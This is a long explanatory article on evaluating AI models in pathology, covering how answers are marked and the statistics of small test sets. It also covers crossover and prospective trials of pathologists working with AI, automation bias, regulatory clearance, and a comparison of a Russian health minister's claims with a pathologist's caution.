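Four common rules for marking an open diagnosis can give different results for the same answer, whereas two HER2 scores can be marked by checking whether they match. Suppose the pathologist's diagnosis is "invasive melanoma, skin of the back" and the model's answer is "dysplastic naevus, skin of the back". A dysplastic naevus is an abnormal but non-cancerous mole.

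| Rule | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Wrong | The diseases are different |
| Right disease group | Right | Both are growths of pigment cells |
| Right organ | Right | Both are in the skin |
| Benign or malignant | Wrong | The naevus is benign and the melanoma is malignant |

If the right disease group or organ counts as partial agreement, diagnosing an invasive melanoma as a mildly dysplastic naevus adds to the model's score. In the scheme that Elmore and colleagues used, a mildly dysplastic naevus needs no further treatment, while an invasive melanoma requires removing at least a centimetre of skin around it. A doctor who relied on the model might leave a cancer untreated.

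The answer "squamous cell carcinoma, skin of the back" would also pass two of the four rules. It names the wrong cancer, but the patient would at least get further treatment. A single category of partial agreement counts the two answers as equally good.

Suppose that 50 of the 200 answers agree fully with the reports and another 36 agree partly. Counting partial matches as correct gives a headline figure of 43%, compared with 25% if only exact matches count. If 20 of the partial matches call a cancer benign, the 43% includes 20 potentially dangerous errors.

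Counting the correct organ as partial agreement is a problem in a study like Leiman's, because once the researchers have named the organ, a model can get it right by repeating it. Leiman's team probably did not count the organ alone when they had named it, since far more than 30% of the answers would then have matched.

Exact matching is too strict for routine use. In Elmore and colleagues' study, 36 pathologists used 18 different terms for one skin slide, although many of those terms would have led to the same treatment. Grouping answers by treatment avoids penalising a model for its choice of words, but it works only where doctors have agreed on how to treat each diagnosis.

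Another option is to grade the wrong answers. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, experts divided ChatGPT's wrong diagnoses of mouth photographs into plausible and implausible ones. This helps show whether a model is reasoning sensibly or answering at random. It does not measure how dangerous the errors are, because mistaking a melanoma for a benign naevus is often plausible.

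A small change to a marking rule can change the result substantially. *Critical evaluation of artificial intelligence as a digital twin of pathologists* (Eminaga, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI system's prostate cancer grades with those of pathologists. The grade depends partly on the tumour's secondary growth pattern. When the researchers raised the threshold for this pattern from 5% to 10%, agreement on surgical specimens rose from a kappa of 0.44 to 0.64. Researchers should settle the marking rules in advance, because choosing a threshold after seeing the results can easily make a model look better than it is.

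### Blinded marking and harmful errors

The person who marks the answers should not know which mode produced them. Someone who expects clinical data to help may be more generous to a borderline answer from a model that had the data. Even with the label hidden, the wording of an answer can reveal the mode. For example, an answer that mentions the patient's diarrhoea shows that the model had the referral. The researchers could cut each answer down to the diagnosis, shuffle the answers from all three modes together and have two people mark them independently. They could also mix in a second pathologist's diagnoses, so that the markers apply the same standard to people and machines.

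The model's answers should also not influence the reference diagnosis. A pathologist who is unsure of a diagnosis may change it to match a persuasive one from the AI. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* avoided this by setting the correct answers for its error-detection tasks before running any model. Leiman's team may have avoided it too, if the laboratory issued its reports before the experiment began.

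Blinding makes the marks fairer, but it does not separate serious errors from trivial ones. Giving each kind of error a penalty can do that. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for a missed cancer, 5 for a false diagnosis of cancer, and 1 for a wrong name that would not change treatment. Two models that each get 160 of 200 cases right could then have different total penalties, because one model's 40 errors could be more serious than the other's.

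| Error | Penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 10 | 10 cases | 2 cases |
| False diagnosis of cancer | 5 | 10 cases | 4 cases |
| Wrong name, same treatment | 1 | 20 cases | 34 cases |
| Total penalty | | 170 | 74 |

Both models are 80% accurate, but model A's errors are more than twice as harmful by this measure. The penalties are a matter of judgement. False alarms can do serious harm too, and the B-Path researchers suggest that overdiagnosis by pathologists may lead to unnecessary treatment of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer confined to the milk ducts. It is therefore best to publish the number of errors of each kind so that other doctors can apply their own penalties. Readers can't tell from Leiman's account whether the models missed many cancers or none.

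## Working out how much 200 scans can show

Even with perfect marking, a different set of 200 samples would have produced slightly different percentages. A model that matches the pathologist on 43% of everything a laboratory receives might match 80 samples in one set of 200 and 93 in the next. A confidence interval shows how large this chance variation could be. The RT interview gives no intervals for Leiman's figures, but anyone can calculate them from a percentage and a number of samples. The number of separate samples is unknown, so every interval below assumes a value for it.

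### Confidence intervals for the three percentages

Assume first that each percentage describes one model's answers on 200 separate samples. A good method for this kind of figure is the Wilson interval:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of samples, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. For the 8% result, p is 0.08 and n is 200:

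- p + z²/(2n) = 0.08 + 0.0096 = 0.0896
- z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) = 1.96 × √(0.000368 + 0.000024) = 0.0388
- 1 + z²/n = 1.0192

The lower limit is (0.0896 − 0.0388) ÷ 1.0192, or 5.0%, and the upper limit is (0.0896 + 0.0388) ÷ 1.0192, or 12.6%. The same calculation gives 24% to 37% for the 30% result and 36% to 50% for the 43% result.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4% to 12% for the 8% result but is less reliable on small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests of language models. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the model could never make a mistake. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one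 instead.

An interval of 36% to 50% is fairly wide. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found that models that classify medical images typically need about 250 test cases for an interval 10 percentage points wide. For a model that scores 43%, an interval that narrow would take about 375 cases, because scores near 50% vary most from one set of samples to another. Halving the width to 5 points would take about four times as many.

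These intervals don't account for hand-picked cases or lenient marking. Those problems can shift a percentage by any amount, and a larger sample does not reduce them.

### Several scans of the same sample

The calculation above treats every scan as separate evidence. Suppose instead that the 200 scans came from about 67 samples, each scanned on all three scanners. A model that misreads a sample on one scanner will probably misread it on the others, since the tissue is the same. If it always gave the same answer for all three scans, the second and third would add no information about how often the model is right, and the 200 scans would be equivalent to only 67 separate scans.

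| Reported agreement | Worth 200 samples | Worth 100 samples | Worth 67 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% to 13% | 4% to 15% | 4% to 17% |
| 30% | 24% to 37% | 22% to 40% | 20% to 42% |
| 43% | 36% to 50% | 34% to 53% | 32% to 55% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic even if the researchers scanned every sample three times, because Leiman said answers could differ between scanners. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of scans by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of scans per sample and r is the correlation between results for the same sample. With three scans and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2, so 200 scans give as much information as 100 separate samples. The middle column would also apply if the researchers had used 100 separate samples in the three-mode experiment and the other 100 in the second experiment.

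Leiman's team have the individual results, so they would not have to guess the correlation. They could draw 67 samples at random from their 67, allowing repeats, keep all the scans of each sample drawn, and recalculate the percentage. If they repeated this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the percentages would form an interval. Chandrahas's (2026) software package for analysing tests of language models, *evalci*, includes this method for cases where a model answers the same question several times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses it for several wordings of one question. An easier option is to choose one scanner in advance for the main result and use the other scans only to study scanner effects.

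### Comparing the three modes

The three modes were apparently tested on the same samples, so a paired comparison is possible. It counts the samples whose results changed between two modes. Checking whether the intervals for 30% and 43% overlap doesn't account for the fact that a sample that is easy in one mode is likely to be easy in the other.

These invented counts for 200 samples would give Leiman's percentages:

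| | Agreed with clinical data | Did not agree with clinical data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with organ only | 50 | 10 | 60 (30%) |
| Did not agree with organ only | 36 | 104 | 140 |
| Total | 86 (43%) | 114 | 200 |

The 154 samples with the same result in both modes don't help show which mode is better. In the other 46, adding clinical data turned 36 disagreements into agreements and 10 agreements into disagreements. If the data made no real difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the split should be close to 23 and 23.

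McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even by squaring the difference between the two counts and dividing by their sum: (36 − 10)² ÷ (36 + 10) = 14.7. A value this large would arise by chance about once in 8,000 experiments (p ≈ 0.0001). The paired 95% interval for the improvement is about 7 to 19 percentage points, compared with 4 to 22 if the two modes had used different samples.

Leiman doesn't give the paired counts, but her percentages limit them. The evidence for an improvement would be weakest if as many results as possible changed between modes, with the model never agreeing with the pathologist on the same sample in both. On 200 separate samples, that would mean 86 gains and 60 losses, and McNemar's test would give 26² ÷ 146 = 4.6 (p ≈ 0.03). So if the figures describe one model on 200 separate samples, the rise from 30% to 43% is unlikely to be due to chance, whatever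 the paired counts were.

With only 67 samples, the same rise would mean going from about 20 agreements to 29. In the worst case this gives 9² ÷ 49 = 1.7 (p ≈ 0.2), which chance could easily produce. If no sample got worse, the 9 gains would be convincing (p ≈ 0.004). The evidence for the rise from 8% to 30% is stronger, because going from about 5 agreements to 20 gives 15² ÷ 25 = 9 (p ≈ 0.003) even in the worst case. Naming the organ therefore almost certainly increased agreement, but the strength of the evidence that clinical data increased it further depends on the number of samples. Neither result helps to decide whether the models were interpreting tissue or guessing.

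Three modes allow three comparisons, and each adds a chance of a false positive. Under Holm's method, one of the corrections in Chandrahas's software, the smallest of the three p-values must be below 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05. Corrections like this can change conclusions even in large tests. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine language models on 14,042 questions and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between models ranked next to each other could be due to chance.

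### Pooling two models

If Leiman's percentages combine both models, the intervals may describe neither of them. Suppose that with clinical data one model agreed with the pathologist on 140 of 200 samples and the other on 32. The combined agreement is 172 of 400, or 43%. Treating the 400 answers as independent gives an interval of 38% to 48%, which looks more precise than before. But the better model's interval is 63% to 76%, and the worse model's is 12% to 22%. A laboratory that rejected both models because of the 43% would be rejecting one that agreed with the pathologist on 70% of samples.

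Pooling can also hide whether both models benefit from the referral or only one.

Separate figures would reveal a difference as large as 70% against 16%, but 200 samples are far too few to rank two similar models. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. Among papers on classifying images, the median test set had 500 images and the median gap in accuracy between the best two methods was 1 percentage point. They estimate that confirming such a gap would take at least eight times as many images. Only 13% of these papers used a statistical test to support their claims.

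### Rare diseases

The 200 samples may have included dozens of diseases. If there were 50, each would have 4 samples on average. Suppose a model diagnoses all 4 samples of one disease correctly. The Wilson interval is 51% to 100%, so the model might be nearly perfect or might miss almost half of such cases. A model that is right 60% of the time would still get all 4 right in 13% of such tests. With one mistake in 4, the interval is 30% to 95%.

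The sarcoma study by Chai and colleagues had roughly 100 cases per diagnosis, which is much more informative. A model that got 90 of 100 right would have an interval of 83% to 94%. But if a disease makes up 1% of a laboratory's work, collecting 100 cases means examining about 10,000 consecutive samples.

Common diseases dominate the overall percentage, which makes it more precise but a poor guide to performance on rare ones. Researchers sometimes use balanced accuracy instead, which averages the scores for each disease so that a rare disease counts as much as a common one. But this average depends heavily on the diseases with the fewest cases. André and colleagues found that balanced accuracy needed about three times as many cases as ordinary accuracy for its confidence intervals to be similarly reliable.

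### Showing that a model misses fewer than 1% of cancers

Before letting a model clear slides without a pathologist, a laboratory would need to know how often the model misses a cancer. Suppose the laboratory wants to be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 1% of cancers. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of no misses in n cancers would be 0.99 to the power of n. That chance falls below 5% at n = 299, so the laboratory would need to test the model on 299 separate cancers without a miss.

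By the rule of three, when a model makes no mistakes in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3 ÷ n. If all 200 of Leiman's samples had been cancers and the model had found every one, the upper limit on its miss rate would have been about 1.5%. If only 50 had been cancers and the model had found them all, the limit would have been about 6%.

A test that allows one miss needs 473 cancers, and one that allows two needs 628. A good model could easily fail the test with 299. If its true miss rate were 0.5%, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cancers without a miss. To have an 80% chance of showing that this model's miss rate is below 1%, the laboratory would need roughly 1,900 cancers, or about 7,600 samples if a quarter of them were cancers.

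Leiman's 200 scans were enough to reveal large problems with the models' answers, but showing that a model is safe would take a much larger study. She did not claim to have measured a miss rate.

### What a full report should state

Readers could make most of these calculations if studies published the necessary counts. The current guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic AI is STARD-AI, which extends STARD, an older guideline for diagnostic tests. STARD-AI appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 15 September 2025, according to the catalogue entry *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (EQUATOR Network, 2025). *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* lists its main additions, which include where the data came from, how people labelled and processed them, and whether anyone tested the model on outside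 data.

Two more checklists, MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM, cover models that answer in words. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used them to check 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. All the studies named the model, but only 28% gave its exact version, 41% gave the full prompts, and 23% reported how many times the researchers had asked each question. So even journal articles often omit details that are missing from Leiman's interview.

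Based on these guidelines, a full report of her study would state:

- where the samples came from, how the researchers chose them, and how many patients, samples and scans there were
- how the researchers scanned and processed the slides, and what images each model received
- each model's name, exact version and settings, and the dates of the tests
- the full prompts, the number of attempts per scan, and how the researchers combined repeated answers
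- who made the reference diagnoses and marked the answers, and what information they had
- a table of each model's answers against the reference diagnoses, including refusals and missing results
- confidence intervals that allow for repeated scans, paired comparisons of the modes, and any correction for multiple comparisons
- separate results for each scanner, type of sample and major disease group, with the number of cases in each

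## Testing whether the doctor and the AI do better together

In Belousova's interview, Leiman describes AI as a possible assistant and does not want it to diagnose patients by itself. She says the doctor should check its extra hypotheses against the clinical picture and examination findings before making the final decision.

An assistant can be useful even if it is usually wrong, so a model could help pathologists even though her percentages look poor. Suppose a pathologist diagnoses a stomach biopsy as gastritis and a model suggests lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells that can resemble inflammation. The pathologist can look again and order an antibody stain. A wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes and the price of a stain, while a correct one gets the patient treated for a cancer that the pathologist had missed.

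How much an AI assistant helps a doctor depends on how often it is right when the doctor is wrong, and on how much work it takes to find those cases. A model that is 95% accurate can't correct any of the doctor's mistakes if it makes the same ones.

### Why agreement with a report can't test this

Leiman's experiments could not measure how often a model was right when the pathologist was wrong. A cancer that only the model found would have counted as a disagreement and lowered the score as much as a mistake by the model.

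An expert panel could fix the scoring, but it would not show whether doctors would reject the AI's correct suggestions or accept its wrong ones. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* acknowledges that its prostate system was tested without a doctor, so the researchers could not tell whether it would make pathologists faster or more accurate. They list several jobs the system might do, such as picking out suspicious cases for early attention or checking for missed cancers after the pathologist has finished. Each would need a separate test.

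### The cost of extra hypotheses

Even in Leiman's best mode, 57% of the answers did not agree with the pathologist's at all. Suppose a laboratory uses a model like this as a second reader and, to use invented figures, its pathologists miss something important in 1 case out of 100 and the model catches half of these misses.

In 200 cases, the model would catch one of two real misses. To find it, the laboratory would have to review about 114 differences. At five minutes each, the reviews would take a pathologist about nine and a half hours, not counting any extra stains.

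The general formula is:

reviews per miss found = differences per 100 cases ÷ (misses per 100 cases × share of misses caught)

| Differences per 100 cases | Misses per 100 cases | Share of misses caught | Reviews per miss found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 1 | 50% | 114 |
| 57 | 1 | 10% | 570 |
| 57 | 5 | 50% | 23 |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 20 |

The last row shows the possible gain from reviewing only the differences that would change treatment, assuming there are 10 of these per 100 cases and they include the same misses. Even 114 reviews might be worthwhile to find one melanoma, but hardly to correct the name of a harmless polyp.

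Reviews can also introduce errors. Of the 114 differences in the first row, about 113 are false leads. If the pathologist accepts 1% of them, that adds roughly one error and cancels the benefit. Leiman's plan therefore works only if doctors are very good at rejecting bad suggestions.

### Pathologists with and without AI

The usual way to test whether a doctor and an AI do better together is a crossover study. Each pathologist diagnoses the same cases twice, once with the AI and once without, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. Some start with the AI and others without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

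Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, ran a study like this with eight pathologists, four senior and four junior. Each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the AI, four weeks apart. The tasks included telling benign from malignant tissue during an operation and working out which organ a tumour had spread from. With the AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% and the median time per diagnosis fell by 18.3%.

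Agreement between the pathologists rose from a kappa of 0.55 to 0.76, and accuracy rose as well. The rise in accuracy matters because a shared hint can raise agreement even when the hint is wrong.

A similar study of breast tissue, *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), collected 3,824 readings from eight pathologists. The pathologists again performed better and worked faster with AI.

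In the breast study, the researchers selected cases so that each diagnosis was about equally common. This uses the eight specialists' time efficiently, but it can give the AI more chances to help than it would have in a laboratory where most cases are straightforward. In both studies, the pathologists also answered set questions about one organ, using a model trained for that organ. The results are good evidence for specialised assistants, but they provide little evidence about a general-purpose model that suggests any disease in any tissue.

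### A trial in routine work

Crossover studies take place outside patient care, so a pathologist's carelessness harms nobody. A prospective study follows new cases as they reach the laboratory. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) ran one, called Articulate Pro, at hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol, and reported it in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. They used Paige Prostate, a commercial system that flags suspicious slides and grades any cancer. They collected 1,613 cases over about two years from June 2022, 1,049 of them with AI.

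They introduced the AI gradually. Pathologists diagnosed the first 564 cases without it. After a small pilot, two of the hospitals used the AI as a second reader for 386 cases. The pathologist completed the diagnosis, including any extra stains, and locked it in the study's software before seeing the AI's answer. If the pathologist's and the AI's diagnoses differed on whether the patient had cancer or, in most cases, on the cancer's grade, the pathologist had to order a stain or ask a colleague before issuing the report. Finally, in 604 cases at all three hospitals, pathologists could consult the AI from the start.

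The second-reader stage was very close to what Leiman proposes. The rules required a review in 142 of the 386 cases (37%), and pathologists chose to review another 16. They changed the report in 21 cases (5.4% of the 386), nearly always to correct the grade. Five of those changes, or 1.3% of all cases (95% interval 0.6% to 3.0%), could have affected the patient's care.

That is about 8 reviews per changed report, and 32 per change that could have affected care. The workload is much lighter than in the invented example, probably because Paige Prostate deals with one organ and has few possible answers.

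The study does not establish that all 21 changes were improvements, because it had no independent panel, and colleagues who gave second opinions could see both the pathologist's and the AI's conclusions. The AI also does not deserve all the credit for finding the one cancer in a biopsy that the pathologist had first called benign. The pathologist had already noticed the suspicious spot and considered ordering a stain, but held off because they expected the AI to flag it.

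Pathologists needed antibody stains less often when they could use the AI from the start. The share of cases with these stains fell from 39% to 24% at one hospital, from 26% to 14% at another, and from 40% to 21% at the third. Reports were ready an average of 30 hours sooner at one hospital, with no clear change at the other two.

The researchers compared earlier cases with later ones, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to the results. They also did not follow the patients to see whether having fewer stains harmed anyone. Paige helped design the study and write the paper but did not take part in the analysis.

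### When wrong advice changes a right answer

Leiman relies on the doctor to catch the AI's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement would have been better, can make the doctor catch fewer of them.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) compared the estimates of 28 pathology experts with and without an AI's help. Most of the experts had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, which matters because some genetic tests need enough tumour in the sample. They did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

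The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one such test. In 67 of the 560 estimates with AI, the expert switched sides to match the AI. Switching corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times (7% of the 560 estimates). Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI, so AI can improve estimates on average and still do harm at the cutoff where a decision changes.

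The 7% could understate the problem, because it includes images on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. It could also overstate the problem, because everyone did the AI round second and no group repeated the task without AI, so some experts may have changed their minds regardless of the AI. In the skin study by Elmore and colleagues, pathologists moved a third of the slides to a different class when they saw them again.

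Half of the estimates had a 10-second countdown. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, but it made the errors bigger. The final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

Missed cancers are a more serious test. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a crossover study in which eight pathologists diagnosed 115 biopsies from the larynx. In 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer, they missed the cancer about 54 times without the AI and 35 times with it.

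The AI missed the cancer on six slides, so the pathologists received wrong advice in 48 readings. They still found the cancer in 29 of those readings and missed it in 19. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had found the cancer when working without the AI. The AI prevented many more missed cancers than it caused, but in those five readings the patient would have been better off without it.

The software had marked its answers on all six slides as low-confidence. Less experienced pathologists followed some of these answers anyway, even when the AI had called a cancer harmless or only mildly abnormal. The specialists who went wrong diagnosed a severe precancerous change, a less dangerous mistake.

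Other experiments have found much larger effects. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020) tested pathologists on liver cancers with an AI assistant.

| Cases | Accuracy without AI | With AI, when it was right | With AI, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Hardest | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

Some of the fall from 76% to 31% may not be due to the AI's influence. The cases an AI gets wrong are probably harder than average for people too, so the pathologists might have scored well below 76% on them even without the AI.

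An experiment with breast X-rays avoided much of this problem by using simulated advice, so the researchers could choose when it was wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 80% with correct suggestions to 20% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

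This shows how far a trusted suggestion can mislead even experts, but not how often that happens in a hospital. A real tool may be wrong less often, and its mistakes may be easier to spot. Results vary so widely across these experiments that a laboratory would need to measure the effect for its own tool and doctors.

### Having the doctor answer first

The obvious remedy is to have the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, as in the second-reader stage of Articulate Pro. The doctor then has to look at the slide without a hint, and has a written answer to defend. The laboratory can also see each time the doctor changed the diagnosis, and later check whether the change was right.

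*iSight* (2026) shows how pathologists behave under this arrangement. The pathologists judged the location and strength of antibody stains in tissue and how many cells were stained, and then saw an AI's answers. On two sets of images, they mostly kept their own answers when the AI disagreed, but switched to the AI's in 18% to 34% of disagreements, depending on the question. These rates are far above the 1% that would cancel the benefit in the invented example, so a model with 113 false leads for every real catch would be dangerous unless doctors rejected its suggestions much more often.

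None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. The case for having doctors answer first therefore rests mostly on common sense, with support from a trial in which Elmore and colleagues found that pathologists were more likely to agree with an earlier opinion if they had seen it.

Having pathologists answer before they see the AI's diagnosis also takes time. The third Articulate Pro hospital gave up after only 11 cases in the second-reader stage because of the detailed data entry and compulsory reviews. Normal use would remove some of that work, which was for research, but not the reviews. The reduction in stains came from the stage where pathologists could see the AI's answer from the start. A pathologist who must finish the diagnosis first will already have ordered the stains, so a hospital may have to choose between the safer arrangement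 and saving money on stains.

Other safeguards are easier to add. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up warning when the AI's confidence is low, and training for young pathologists on how AI can bias them. Browning and colleagues recommend that pathologists keep examining all the tissue on a slide, including the parts the AI has not flagged. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises running a new tool at first without showing its answers to the diagnosing doctors. The laboratory can use that period to count disagreements and decide who will settle them.

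Doctors' habits may change once a tool is in everyday use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have started checking less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but it is too crude a measure to reveal a few missed or wrongly diagnosed clots.

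A laboratory could check for complacency by occasionally giving its pathologists archived cases with deliberately wrong AI answers. If the pathologists accept more of these wrong answers each year, their review is becoming a weaker safeguard.

### Relying on AI more for narrow tasks

Leiman's caution makes most sense for open diagnosis. There is a good case for relying on AI more than she suggests for some narrow tasks, such as counting immune cells in breast cancer. In several types of breast cancer, patients tend to do better when more of these cells have entered the tumour. A pathologist can estimate the number under a microscope, but the work is tedious and many hospitals do not do it routinely.

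Two Australian-led studies in *The Lancet Oncology* used data from more than 5,600 patients, according to Xinhua's *AI as good as humans at predicting breast cancer outcomes* (2026). In one, cell counts by AI and pathologists differed somewhat but predicted patients' outcomes similarly well. In the other, AI also mapped where the cells clustered, which improved the prediction. The researchers recommend wider use of AI for this task, especially where no pathologist is available.

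The researchers could check both the AI and the pathologists against what later happened to the patients, so they didn't have to use either as the reference standard for the other. Many hospitals would also otherwise do no count at all, and improving on that is much easier than beating a specialist's diagnosis. But a pathologist still has to diagnose breast cancer before the count means anything.

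Guo and colleagues studied a different way to reduce pathologists' work. In a study of 1,357 consecutive patients, they estimated that acting on only the model's most confident answers could avoid a second review in 68.8% of lung biopsy cases. All the positive results in that group were correct. They have not yet shown that patients do as well when the hospital actually skips those reviews.

### What regulators have cleared

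In September 2021, Paige Prostate became the first AI pathology product authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the review *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*. Browning and colleagues explain that the FDA authorised its cancer detector for use as a second reader. The detector labels each prostate biopsy slide as suspicious or not, and marks the most suspicious spot. It also has the regulatory marks required for sale in Britain and the European Union, for the image formats of the scanners used in Articulate Pro.

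Such a clearance covers a particular product for a particular use, and does not extend to chatbots or other organs. Leiman does not say whether any regulator had cleared either of her models.

Clearance also doesn't show how much a tool helps. Two months after the FDA's decision, NICE, which advises Britain's health service on treatments and technology, described the evidence for Paige Prostate as low to moderate and called for studies of British patients. Articulate Pro began the following year and supplied some of the evidence NICE wanted.

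### Leiman's caution and the health minister's claim

Russia's health minister, Mikhail Murashko, sounded far more enthusiastic than Leiman. On 4 December 2026, four weeks after Leiman's interview, he told a congress of young scientists in St Petersburg that some publications had found a 20% improvement in diagnostic quality with AI, and that others had found a larger one. RIA Novosti's *Мурашко заявил о повышении качества медицинской диагностики благодаря ИИ* (2026) quotes him but doesn't name the publications or explain how they measured quality. Its headline turns his remark into a general claim that AI has raised the quality of diagnosis by more than 20%.

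An improvement can sound larger or smaller depending on how it is expressed. In the lung study by Guo and colleagues, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points, which is a relative improvement of 10%, or a 51% reduction in errors. All three figures are correct, and a minister or a company could choose whichever suited their purpose.

A figure of 20% is believable for some tools. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* cites a study in which an early version of Paige Prostate raised pathologists' sensitivity from 74% to 90%, a relative gain of 22%. But that study tested one narrow task on 232 scans, so its result would not support a claim about diagnosis in general.

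Murashko and Leiman were also largely talking about different things. Murashko was describing programs that analyse medical images. The examples he gave in September, as reported by RIA Novosti (2 September 2026), included CT, X-rays and mammography but not tissue slides. He later said that more than 2 million examinations a month in Russia involve AI (RIA Novosti, 26 November 2026). Leiman was describing two unnamed models that worked on tissue without a doctor's help. AI could therefore improve radiologists' work and still do badly in her experiments.

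Murashko's and Leiman's statements conflict on consistency. Murashko said the programs give every patient a conclusion of the same high quality, wherever the examination took place. Leiman found that a model could give different answers for the same sample when the scanner changed. Her finding concerns tissue, but the scanner differences that may cause it are similar to differences between machines in radiology, so his claim needs evidence from many hospitals and machines.

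In an interview on 26 November, Murashko also said that AI nearly doubles the detection of breast disease, according to Valeria Shafirko of the Russian news service Vesti. Higher detection is good if the extra findings are real and matter to the patient. Without the number of false alarms, nobody can tell how much of the increase benefits patients.

The minister and the pathologist agree on supervision. Andrei Mamaev of Vesti reports that, in the same interview, Murashko said doctors systematically recheck the AI's conclusions. Murashko also said that the authorities block a tool through Roszdravnadzor, the federal health regulator, if it becomes even slightly less reliable, and that this has already happened. He did not name the tools or say how much reliability they had lost.

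According to a Vesti headline from the same day, the minister said that the final diagnosis remains with the doctor, which is almost exactly Leiman's position. His remark is not law, though, and it does not settle who would be liable if a doctor signed a wrong diagnosis that an AI had suggested.
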